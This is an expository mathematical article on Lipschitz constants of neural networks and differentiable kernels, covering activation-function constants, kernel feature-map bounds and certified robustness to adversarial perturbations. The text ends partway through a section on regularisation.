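# Lipschitz constants of differentiable kernels and neural networks: how they are bounded and what they say about robustness

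## What a Lipschitz constant is and how derivatives determine it

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, then moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input lies. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). He wrote down a version of the condition in 1864 while studying Fourier series, and about a decade later used it to guarantee that a differential equation has only one solution (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

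Machine learning researchers took up the constant because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough that a trained model gets them wrong. Biggio and co-authors showed that an attacker could use such changes to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and co-authors independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term. As a partial explanation, they treated the network as a chain of operations, bounded how much the chain could amplify a disturbance, and found the bounds very large. A small bound proves that small changes to the input cannot move the network's outputs far, but a large bound does not prove that the network is fragile, because the bound may be loose.

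A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to each coordinate of the result. A common activation is ReLU, which maps z to max(0, z). In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Dividing the margin by a suitable multiple of a Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius, and no change to the input within that radius can alter the prediction. The predicted label has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps from one class to another at a boundary, so every Lipschitz statement about a classifier concerns its scores.

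### Constants, bounds and estimates

Let f map a set X in one normed space into another normed space, with ‖·‖ for the length of a vector in either. The Lipschitz constant of f on X is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all x, y in X.

Equivalently, L is the supremum (least upper bound) of the slopes ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. Some functions have no finite constant. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² between x and y is |x + y|, which is unbounded on the real line. On the interval from −3 to 3, however, the function has constant 6.

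The global constant covers the whole input space, while a local constant covers a stated region, usually a ball around one input, and can be far smaller. A global constant has to hold even for inputs that are far apart, so it may not reflect how a network behaves near a given input, as *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) points out. Papers use these terms differently. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, reserves "local Lipschitz constant" for the limit as the ball shrinks to a point. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, apply "Lipschitz constant" to any factor that satisfies the inequality, even if it isn't the smallest.

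The exact Lipschitz constant of most networks is unknown. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. In practice, people use either a sampled estimate, which is at most the true constant, or a certified bound, which is at least the true constant. In the earlier example of x² on [−3, 3], the constant is 6. The slope between 1 and 2 is 3, and the slope between 2.9 and 3 is 5.9. Sampling more pairs can bring the highest observed slope closer to 6 but never above it. A crude argument might prove only that no slope exceeds 10, so 10 is a certified bound. A robustness guarantee needs a certified bound because a sampled estimate may have missed the steepest pair.

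### From slopes to derivatives

Checking every pair of inputs is out of the question. For a continuously differentiable function it is enough to look at each point once. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and for a small step v the output changes by approximately J(x)v. Its operator norm ‖J(x)‖ is the largest value of ‖J(x)v‖ over all steps v of length 1. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. If X is open and convex, then

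L = sup ‖J(x)‖, with the supremum over all x in X.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lipschitz constant* entry states this result for convex Euclidean domains. The proof has two halves.

To show that L is at most the supremum, write M for the supremum and pick any x and y in X. The point x + t(y − x) travels from x to y as t runs from 0 to 1, and by the chain rule f changes along the way at the rate J(x + t(y − x))(y − x). Integrating that rate recovers the whole difference:

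f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt.

The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, and ‖J(·)(y − x)‖ is at most M‖y − x‖ at every point of the segment. Therefore ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ M‖y − x‖, so L ≤ M.

To show that M ≤ L, fix a point x in X and a direction v of length 1. For every small enough h > 0, the point x + hv lies in X, so ‖f(x + hv) − f(x)‖ / h ≤ L. As h goes to 0, the left side tends to ‖J(x)v‖, so ‖J(x)v‖ ≤ L. This holds for every point and every direction, so M ≤ L.

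Convexity is needed only in the first half, where the segment must stay inside X for the integral to make sense. The theorem can fail without it. Let X consist of the two intervals (−1, 0) and (0.01, 1), and let f equal 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The derivative is 0 everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is 100 because inputs about 0.01 apart can have outputs 1 apart. The theorem can also fail on a connected domain. Let X be the flat ring between radius 1 and radius 2, cut along the positive horizontal axis, and let f be the angle of a point, from 0 to 2π. The gradient has length 1/r, which is below 1 throughout, but the Lipschitz constant is infinite because points on either side of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their angles differ by nearly 2π.

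Published statements of the theorem sometimes omit the convexity condition. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, require only that the set be open, and the pair of intervals is a counterexample to their wording. The omission rarely matters in practice, since robustness work mostly uses balls and boxes, which are convex.

### Functions with corners

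ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a ReLU network has corners where the input to one of its neurons passes through 0. By Rademacher's theorem, however, a Lipschitz function on an open set is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of volume zero. On a convex domain, its Lipschitz constant still equals the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over the points where J(x) exists.

The integral proof needs one change, because the segment from x to y might lie entirely in the exceptional set. That set has zero volume, so almost every parallel copy of the segment meets it in a set of length zero, and the integral formula holds on each such copy. We can choose these copies to approach the original segment, and the inequality for x and y then follows by continuity.

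Clarke's generalised Jacobian gives another way to state the result. At a point x, it is the set of all limits of Jacobians J(xᵢ) along sequences of points xᵢ that converge to x and at which f is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at 0 the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. Where f is continuously differentiable, the set contains only J(x). Jordan and Dimakis showed that the local constant equals the largest norm in these sets over the region, for vector-valued functions and any choice of norms on inputs and outputs. The norm of a weighted average of matrices is at most the largest norm among them, so the points where f is not differentiable do not raise the supremum. *LipBaB* (2021), which presents an exact algorithm for ReLU networks, therefore leaves them out of the calculation.

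Software can still compute the wrong derivative at a corner. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The deep-learning library PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Maximising the computed derivative would therefore give twice the true Lipschitz constant. The error occurs because two neurons switch at the same point of a one-dimensional input. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the chain rule returns only elements of the generalised Jacobian when a network is in "general position", which implies that no more neurons switch at one point than the input has dimensions. The weights that violate general position form a set of measure zero.

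### Sums, compositions and the choice of norm

Write L(f) for the constant of f. Two rules carry most of the later work:

- L(f + g) ≤ L(f) + L(g)
- L(g ∘ f) ≤ L(g) · L(f), where g ∘ f means applying f first and then g

The sum rule follows from the triangle inequality. The composition rule holds because f multiplies a distance by at most L(f) and g multiplies the result by at most L(g), provided both constants use the same norm on the space in between. Gouk and colleagues apply both rules to a residual block, a layer that computes x + φ(x), and get the bound 1 + L(φ). Applying the composition rule layer after layer bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by the product of its layers' constants.

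Both rules can greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The functions x and −x each have constant 1, so the sum rule gives a bound of 2, but their sum is always 0. Similarly, applying ReLU, flipping the sign and applying ReLU again are three steps with constant 1, so the composition rule gives a bound of 1, but the output is always 0.

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure distances between inputs. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, which has gradient (3, 4). With Euclidean distance, the constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the length of a step is its largest absolute coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), both coordinates can change by 1 in a step of length 1, so the constant is 3 + 4 = 7. If the length is the sum of the absolute coordinates (the ℓ₁ norm), the output changes most when the whole step is in x₂, so the constant is 4. In general, the constant of a linear score is the dual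 norm of its gradient, which is the largest change in output that a step of length 1 can produce. With d inputs, the ℓ∞ constant can be as much as √d times the Euclidean one, or about 55 times for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

The Lipschitz constant of a layer Wx + b is the operator norm of W, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another. When inputs and outputs are measured in the same norm, the operator norm is the largest column sum of absolute values for ℓ₁, the largest row sum of absolute values for ℓ∞, and the largest singular value (the spectral norm) for the Euclidean norm.

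### Activation functions

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its derivative is

σ′(z) = e⁻ᶻ / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

The logistic sigmoid σ has derivative s(1 − s), where s = σ(z). Since s(1 − s) = 1/4 − (s − 1/2)², the derivative is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 at z = 0, where s = 1/2. The real line is convex, so the derivative theorem applies and the Lipschitz constant of σ is exactly 1/4. The slope between any two distinct points is smaller than this. Between z = −1 and z = 1, for example, it is about 0.231.

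Softmax turns a vector of scores z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its Jacobian J = diag(p) − ppᵀ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectral norm is the largest value of vᵀJv over unit vectors v. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, bound this norm by writing vᵀJv as Σpᵢvᵢ² − (Σpᵢvᵢ)², the variance of a random number that takes the value vᵢ with probability pᵢ. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and two coordinates of a unit vector differ by at most √2, so the norm is at most 2/4 = 1/2. It approaches 1/2 when two classes share almost all the probability equally. Nair proved that softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2 in every ℓp norm.

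The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of 1/4 is consistent with softmax's 1/2. With two classes, as Gao and Pavel note in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017), each softmax probability is the sigmoid of a score difference. A unit change in the scores changes that difference by at most √2, and the sigmoid multiplies that change by at most 1/4. The two probabilities change by equal and opposite amounts, which contributes another factor of √2, so the product is 1/2.

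Earlier papers gave 1 as the Lipschitz constant of both the sigmoid and softmax. The review by Luo and colleagues corrects Scaman and Virmaux on the sigmoid and Gouk and colleagues on softmax, and Nair lists nine works that assume 1 for softmax. Proofs that used 1 still hold because it is a valid certified bound, but it is loose. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the product bound 4¹⁰ times larger, a factor of roughly a million. A value that is too small is worse because it is not a valid bound. Sampling slopes cannot prove a bound, but a single slope larger than the claimed bound disproves it. Nair uses one pair of ten-dimensional inputs, with a slope of about 0.49999995, to refute a paper by Xu and co-authors that gives 1/4 for softmax.

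Luo and colleagues give the constants in the following table, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and α is a parameter that practitioners usually set below 1.

| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | max(αz, z) | max(1, α) |
| ELU | z if z > 0, otherwise α(eᶻ − 1) | max(1, α) |
| Tanh | tanh(z) | 1 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | 1 |
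| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 1/4 |
| Swish | z·σ(z) | about 1.10 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | about 1.13 |
| Softmax | exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | 1/2 |

Swish and GELU have Lipschitz constants greater than 1, so the common shortcut of treating every activation as 1-Lipschitz does not give a proven bound for networks that use them.

### Kernels and their function spaces

Kernel methods, such as the support vector machine, learn functions built from a kernel. A kernel k(x, x′) is a symmetric measure of similarity between two inputs that is also positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2s²) is a standard example. It equals 1 when the inputs are identical and decreases as the distance between them grows, more slowly when the width s is larger.

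Positive definiteness allows k to act as an inner product. The feature map sends each input x to the function k(x, ·), which records the similarity of x to every other input. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its inner product satisfies ⟨k(x, ·), k(x′, ·)⟩ = k(x, x′), and from this follows the reproducing property:

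f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ for every f in the space and every input x.

Evaluating a function at a point therefore means taking its inner product with that point's image under the feature map. The RKHS norm ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩ measures the size of a function in this space. A trained kernel method typically outputs f = Σᵢ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·), with one weight aᵢ per training input. Its squared norm is ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), a finite sum we can compute exactly from the weights and training inputs.

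## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable kernel

"The Lipschitz constant of a kernel" can mean the constant of any of three functions: k(·, x′), which is the kernel as a function of one input while the other stays fixed; the feature map, with distances between its outputs measured in the RKHS norm; or a trained function h = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·). Robustness depends on the constant of h, and the other two are useful because each leads to a certified bound on it. The constant of k(·, x′) can be finite even when the feature map has no finite constant, as with the Laplace kernel.

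### Kernels that depend only on distance

Many standard kernels have the form k(x, x′) = κ(r), where r = ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance. Hold x′ fixed and move x. The gradient of κ(‖x − x′‖) lies along the line through the two points and has length |κ′(r)|. By the derivative theorem, the constant of k(·, x′) on the whole space is therefore

sup |κ′(r)|, with the supremum over all r > 0.

For the feature map, write φ(x) for the function k(x, ·). Since ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ = k(x, x′), expanding the squared norm gives

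‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′) = 2(κ(0) − κ(r)).

If κ is extended to negative numbers by κ(−r) = κ(r), and the extended function has a second derivative at 0, then its slope at 0 is 0 because it is even. So κ(r) is approximately κ(0) + κ″(0)r²/2 for small r, and the squared distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² is about −κ″(0)r². The ratio ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / r therefore tends to √(−κ″(0)) as r tends to 0, and the Lipschitz constant is at least this limit.

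It is also at most this limit. Cut the segment from x to x′ into n steps of length r/n. By the triangle inequality,

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ n√(2(κ(0) − κ(r/n))),

and the right side tends to r√(−κ″(0)) as n grows. The feature map's constant is therefore exactly √(−κ″(0)).

The Gaussian kernel is κ(r) = exp(−γ²r²/2), where γ is 1 divided by the width. The absolute value of its derivative, −γ²r·exp(−γ²r²/2), is largest at r = 1/γ, where it equals γe^(−1/2). The second derivative at 0 is −γ², so the feature map has Lipschitz constant γ.

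The Matérn-3/2 kernel with length scale ℓ is κ(r) = (1 + ar)e^(−ar), with a = √3/ℓ. Its derivative is κ′(r) = −a²re^(−ar), whose absolute value reaches its maximum of a/e at r = 1/a. Differentiating again gives κ″(0) = −a², so the feature map has Lipschitz constant a.

| Kernel | κ(r) | Constant in one input | Constant of the feature map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | exp(−γ²r²/2) | γe^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607γ | γ |
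| Matérn-3/2 | (1 + √3r/ℓ)exp(−√3r/ℓ) | √3/(eℓ) ≈ 0.637/ℓ | √3/ℓ ≈ 1.732/ℓ |
| Laplace | exp(−r/ℓ) | 1/ℓ | infinite |

The Laplace kernel has a corner at r = 0, so the formula for the feature map does not apply. With ℓ = 1, the feature map sends two inputs 0.0001 apart to points √(2(1 − e^(−0.0001))) ≈ 0.0141 apart, a ratio of about 141. Bringing the inputs 100 times closer makes the ratio about ten times larger, and it grows without bound as the distance between them approaches zero.

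A Lipschitz kernel does still guarantee a weaker kind of continuity. Suppose k(·, x′) has constant at most L for every x′. The squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is the sum of k(x, x) − k(x′, x) and k(x′, x′) − k(x, x′), and each of these is at most L‖x − x′‖. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, deduces that every function f in the RKHS satisfies

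|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2L) · ‖f‖ · √‖x − x′‖.

The square root makes this guarantee weak at the short distances that matter for adversarial examples. With L = 1 and ‖f‖ = 1, a change of 0.0001 in the input could change the output by as much as 0.0141. Fiedler omits the factor ‖f‖ when restating the result as a corollary for Lipschitz kernels, but the inequality fails without it, since doubling f doubles only the left side.

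### A formula for general kernels

For a kernel that does not depend on distance alone, the feature map can be steeper at some inputs than at others. Move from x by a small step h in a direction z of length 1. The squared distance between the two images is

k(x + hz, x + hz) − 2k(x + hz, x) + k(x, x).

Divided by h², this tends to the mixed second derivative of k along z, taken once in each argument and evaluated on the diagonal, where both arguments equal x. Let M(x) be the matrix with entries ∂²k(x, x′)/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ at x′ = x. The limit is zᵀM(x)z, and its largest value over directions z is the largest eigenvalue of M(x), written λ_max(M(x)). The feature map's constant is therefore

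L(φ) = sup √λ_max(M(x)), with the supremum over all inputs x.

For a kernel κ(r), M(x) is −κ″(0) times the identity matrix at every x, which gives back the earlier result. For the polynomial kernel (x·x′)², M(x) = 2‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is 4‖x‖². So this kernel's feature map has Lipschitz constant 2R on a ball of radius R around the origin and no finite constant on the whole space.

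Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, proved the formula for kernels of the form k(x, x′) = ∫ψ(ω, x)ψ(ω, x′)dP(ω), which average products of random features ψ(ω, ·) over a probability distribution P. They make four assumptions:

- The inputs form an open, convex set.
- For almost every ω, the feature ψ(ω, ·) has a Lipschitz constant of at most F(ω), where F² has a finite average.
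- At each input x, ψ(ω, ·) is differentiable for almost every ω.
- The derivative of ψ(ω, ·) at x in any given direction is a measurable function of ω.

Under these assumptions, zᵀM(x)z is the average over ω of the squared derivative of ψ(ω, ·) at x in the direction z. Individual features may have corners, as long as almost none of them has one at each given x. Reverdi and colleagues also note that the version with mixed derivatives holds more widely, whenever the feature map itself is differentiable.

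**Shift-invariant kernels.** A kernel is shift-invariant if it depends only on the difference x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, any such continuous kernel is an average of cosines, κ(x − x′) = κ(0)·E[cos(w·(x − x′))], where w is a random vector of frequencies. Differentiating the cosines twice at 0 gives −∇²κ(0) = κ(0)·E[wwᵀ]. Reverdi and colleagues proved that the feature map is Lipschitz exactly when the second moment E‖w‖² is finite, in which case its Lipschitz constant is √(κ(0)·λ_max(E[wwᵀ])). Earlier work had shown only that a finite second moment is sufficient and that this value is an upper bound.

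The condition explains the table above. For the Gaussian kernel, each frequency is normally distributed with variance γ². For the Laplace kernel, the frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, whose second moment is infinite. The feature map of a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν has constant √(ν/(ν − 1))/ℓ if ν > 1 and no finite constant if ν ≤ 1. The Laplace kernel is the case ν = 1/2, the Matérn-3/2 kernel gives √3/ℓ as before, and the constant approaches the Gaussian value 1/ℓ as ν grows.

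**Infinitely wide ReLU networks.** Let the features be neurons ReLU(w·x + b), where the coordinates of w are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation γ, and b is an independent random bias with a density symmetric about 0 and a finite second moment. Functions in the RKHS of the resulting kernel are two-layer networks with infinitely many neurons, in which training changes only the output weights. The derivative of a neuron along a unit vector z is w·z if w·x + b is positive and 0 if it is negative. Flipping the signs of both w and b doesn't change their distribution or (w·z)², but it turns active neurons off and inactive ones on. The mean squared derivative is therefore half the mean of (w·z)², or γ²/2, for every x and z, so the feature map has Lipschitz constant γ/√2.

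A cruder bound uses each neuron's full Lipschitz constant ‖w‖ and averages the squares, which yields γ√d in d dimensions. For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 inputs, this is 28γ instead of about 0.71γ. The cruder bound is larger because it assumes that the input changes in the worst direction for each neuron separately, whereas a real change has the same direction for all neurons. Reverdi and colleagues compare their value with γ, which they derive from the classical bound for layered networks.

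These results apply to an infinite number of features. Reverdi and colleagues leave open whether the Lipschitz constant of a map made of N random features converges to the infinite-width value. For each N, they drew 3,000 such maps on the interval (−1, 1) and estimated each map's constant from its derivatives at 99 points. For Gaussian, Matérn and ReLU features, the 90th percentile of the estimates approached the theoretical value as N grew. This supports convergence but does not prove it, since the constants were estimated from samples.

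**The Wiener kernel.** Reverdi and colleagues also give a condition under which the feature map has no finite Lipschitz constant, and apply it to the Wiener kernel k(x, x′) = min(x, x′) on the interval (0, 1). As a function of x, this kernel rises with slope 1 until x reaches x′ and then stays flat, so its Lipschitz constant in one input is 1. The squared distance between two feature-map images is x + x′ − 2min(x, x′) = |x − x′|. Dividing the distance by |x − x′| gives the feature map's slope between the two inputs, 1/√|x − x′|, which grows without limit as they approach each other. Correspondingly, the RKHS contains functions that are not Lipschitz, such as x^(3/4), which has RKHS norm √(9/8) ≈ 1.06 but a slope that grows without limit as x approaches 0.

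### Two bounds on a trained function

Let h = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·) be a trained function, and let L_k be the largest constant of k(·, xᵢ) over its centres xᵢ. The sum rule for Lipschitz constants gives the coefficient bound:

L(h) ≤ L_k · Σᵢ|αᵢ|.

The norm bound uses the feature map instead. By the reproducing property, h(x) − h(x′) = ⟨h, φ(x) − φ(x′)⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this inner product by ‖h‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, so

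L(h) ≤ L(φ) · ‖h‖.

Fiedler treats the Cauchy–Schwarz step as a separate result. If the distance between inputs is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, then ‖h‖ is always a valid Lipschitz bound. The second factor, L(φ), converts that distance into the Euclidean one. The norm bound is the best possible given only ‖h‖, because some functions with that norm have Lipschitz constants arbitrarily close to it, but it may be loose for a particular function.

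For the Gaussian kernel on the real line with γ = 1 and centres at 0 and 1, k(0, 1) = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. The coefficient bound is 2 × 0.607 = 1.213 for both weights (1, −1) and weights (1, 1). The squared RKHS norm is α₁² + α₂² + 2α₁α₂ × 0.607, which is 0.787 for weights (1, −1) and 3.213 for weights (1, 1). Since L(φ) = 1, the norm bound equals the RKHS norm.

| Weights | Coefficient bound | Norm bound | True constant |
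|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.213 | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| (1, 1) | 1.213 | 1.793 | 0.949 |

With weights (1, −1), h is steepest halfway between the centres, where its slope is −e^(−1/8) ≈ −0.882. The norm bound is almost exact, while the coefficient bound is too large by more than a third. With weights (1, 1), the two bumps add up to one broad hill that is steepest on its outer sides, and the coefficient bound is tighter. The true constant also depends on the dimension. For inputs in the plane and centres at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the hill is steepest at right angles to the line through the centres, which raises the constant for weights (1, 1) to about 1.071 but leaves both bounds unchanged.

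For a Gaussian kernel, the norm bound is at most √e ≈ 1.65 times the coefficient bound, because ‖h‖ is at most Σᵢ|αᵢ|. The coefficient bound, however, can be arbitrarily many times larger than the norm bound. If the centres are moved to within 0.01 of each other and the weights stay at (1, −1), the two bumps nearly cancel, and both the norm bound and the true constant fall to about 0.01. The coefficient bound stays at 1.213 because it depends only on the absolute values of the weights.

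Both bounds can also be far too large at once. With 100 centres far apart, each with weight 1, the coefficient bound is 60.7 and the norm bound is 10, but the true constant stays near 0.607 because the bumps do not overlap. Both bounds are certified, so a practitioner can compute them and keep the smaller. For the Laplace kernel, only the coefficient bound is available, because L(φ) is infinite.

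### Bounding derivatives numerically

When κ′ or λ_max(M(x)) is too complicated to maximise by hand, interval arithmetic gives a certified bound. It replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it. For example, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. A program that evaluates a derivative this way over a box of inputs returns an interval containing every value of the derivative in that box. Software rounds the endpoints outwards, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. Bounding the entries of M(x) this way also bounds its largest eigenvalue, which is at most the largest row sum of absolute values.

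The intervals can be much wider than necessary. For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, |κ′(r)| = r·e^(−r²/2). This function decreases beyond r = 3, so only the interval from 0 to 3 needs to be checked. On that interval, r is at most 3 and the exponential is at most 1, so interval arithmetic gives a bound of 3, about five times the true maximum of 0.607. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent, although they are never large at the same time. Cutting the interval into 30 equal pieces and taking the largest bound over the pieces lowers the result to 0.667, and using 300 pieces lowers it to 0.613.

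Another method evaluates the gradient on a grid and uses a bound on second derivatives to cover the gaps. Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions, and the matrix of second derivatives of h has spectral norm at most B everywhere. Cut the cube into small cubes of side s and compute ‖∇h‖ at the centre of each. No point of a small cube is farther than s√d/2 from its centre, and the gradient changes by at most B times the distance travelled. Therefore

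sup ‖∇h‖ ≤ (largest value found at a centre) + Bs√d/2.

This works well in one dimension. For the two-centre function with weights (1, 1), the second derivative is at most 2 in absolute value. Dividing the interval from −4 to 5 into 900 cells of length 0.01 gives a correction term of 0.01 and a certified bound of about 0.96, close to the true Lipschitz constant of 0.949. Outside that interval the slope is below 0.003.

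The number of gradient evaluations grows exponentially with the dimension d. Keeping the correction term below ε takes about (B√d/(2ε))^d of them. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means 5 evaluations in one dimension, 64 in two and about 10¹² in ten. A 28-by-28 image would take more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Subdividing boxes for interval arithmetic has the same problem, since halving every side of a box in d dimensions produces 2^d boxes.

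Limiting the gradient at randomly chosen inputs during training does not avoid the problem. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021) found in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* that the number of inputs may have to grow like 1/ε^d before the gradient is within ε of the limit everywhere.

### Replacing the search with an eigenvalue

Cranko and colleagues wanted to control the Lipschitz constant during training because it helps bound the loss when the data shift. They proved that the expected loss under any distribution within transport distance r of the original is at most the average loss plus r times the loss's Lipschitz constant. Transport distance here is the average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other.

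To avoid searching over inputs, they bound the gradient with a single eigenvalue. Let gⱼ be the partial derivative of f with respect to the j-th input coordinate. Suppose that each gⱼ belongs to the RKHS and that k(x, x) = 1 for every x. The reproducing property gives gⱼ(x) = ⟨gⱼ, φ(x)⟩, so

‖∇f(x)‖² = Σⱼ⟨gⱼ, φ(x)⟩².

Since φ(x) has length 1, the sum is at most its maximum over all unit vectors in the RKHS put in place of φ(x). This maximum is λ_max(A), where A is the d-by-d matrix with entries ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. The Lipschitz constant of f is therefore at most √λ_max(A), which can be computed without searching over inputs. The bound is loose to the extent that the maximising unit vector differs from every φ(x).

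The remaining difficulty is to compute A. Cranko and colleagues do this for product kernels, which multiply together a one-dimensional base kernel k₀ for each coordinate. The Gaussian kernel is one of these. The off-diagonal entries of A have exact formulas. The diagonal entries involve inner products between derivatives of k₀, which in general have no closed form, so Cranko and colleagues use the Nyström approximation. It works in three steps:

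1. Draw n one-dimensional points w¹, …, wⁿ, called landmarks.
2. Project each derivative function onto the span of k₀(w¹, ·), …, k₀(wⁿ, ·).
3. Use the inner products of the projections in place of the true ones. This requires only values of k₀ and its derivative at the landmarks.

Projection never lengthens a function, so the approximate eigenvalue is at most the true one and is not by itself a certified bound. Cranko and colleagues show that if the approximate eigenvalue is at most L², then with probability at least 1 − δ the true eigenvalue is at most L² + ε. This requires the number of landmarks to be at least of order 1/ε², with further factors that depend on the kernel and only logarithmically on d and 1/δ. With L = 3 and ε = 1, for example, the Lipschitz constant would be at most √10 ≈ 3.16 with the same probability.

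The probability is only over the random choice of landmarks. If the draw succeeds, the bound holds at every input in the domain, including inputs that an attacker chooses. However, the theorem gives only the order of growth of the number of landmarks needed, so a practitioner cannot use it to calculate how many are enough. It also requires that a few leading eigenfunctions of the base kernel k₀ are bounded and capture most of k₀ and its derivative. Cranko and colleagues proved both conditions for Gaussian and periodic kernels, but left open whether a polynomial number of samples is enough for kernels that are not products.

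For Gaussian and periodic kernels, the approximation is unnecessary. Both are shift-invariant, meaning k₀(x, x′) = κ₀(x − x′), so their derivatives in the two arguments differ only in sign. Differentiating the identity ⟨k₀(x, ·), k₀(x′, ·)⟩ = k₀(x, x′) once in x and once in x′ then shows that the missing inner product is exactly −κ₀″(x − x′). The matrix A therefore has a closed form, and √λ_max(A) is a deterministic certified bound.

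In the two-centre example with the Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, −κ″ equals 1 at distance 0 and 0 at distance 1. On the real line, A is the single number 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for both pairs of weights, so the eigenvalue bound is √2 ≈ 1.414. For weights (1, −1), this is looser than both earlier bounds. For weights (1, 1), it is tighter than the norm bound of 1.793 but looser than the coefficient bound of 1.213.

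Cranko and colleagues tested 100 random Gaussian kernel functions, each centred on 100 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found the eigenvalue bound lower than the norm bound. But for a kernel of width σ, they used max{1/σ, 1} as the feature map's Lipschitz constant, when the exact value is 1/σ. When σ is above 1, this makes their norm bound σ times larger than necessary and exaggerates the advantage of the eigenvalue bound.

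The training procedure limits the approximate eigenvalue to L², which is a convex constraint on the weights. After each round, it uses a local optimiser to search for the input with the steepest gradient, adds that input to the landmarks and trains again. On 400 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with a limit of L = 3, the steepest gradient the optimiser found eventually fell slightly below 3. This value is a sampled estimate, and the theorem does not cover it because it assumes independent random landmarks.

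Cranko and colleagues also attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent, which changes an input step by step to increase the loss. Under attack, the Gaussian kernel classifier stayed more accurate than two neural networks with near-orthogonal weight matrices on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 512 features computed by a separate network rather than the pixels. The attacks had Euclidean size 1 to 6, but the limit on the Lipschitz constant was 100, which certifies a radius of only about 0.007 for each unit of margin. The measured robustness was therefore far greater than the bound could guarantee, though stronger attacks might have reduced it.

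### Controlling the norm through regularisation

Van Waarde and Sepulchre (2021), in *Training Lipschitz continuous operators using reproducing kernels*, call a kernel nonexpansive if its feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The RKHS norm of a function is then itself an upper bound on the function's Lipschitz constant.

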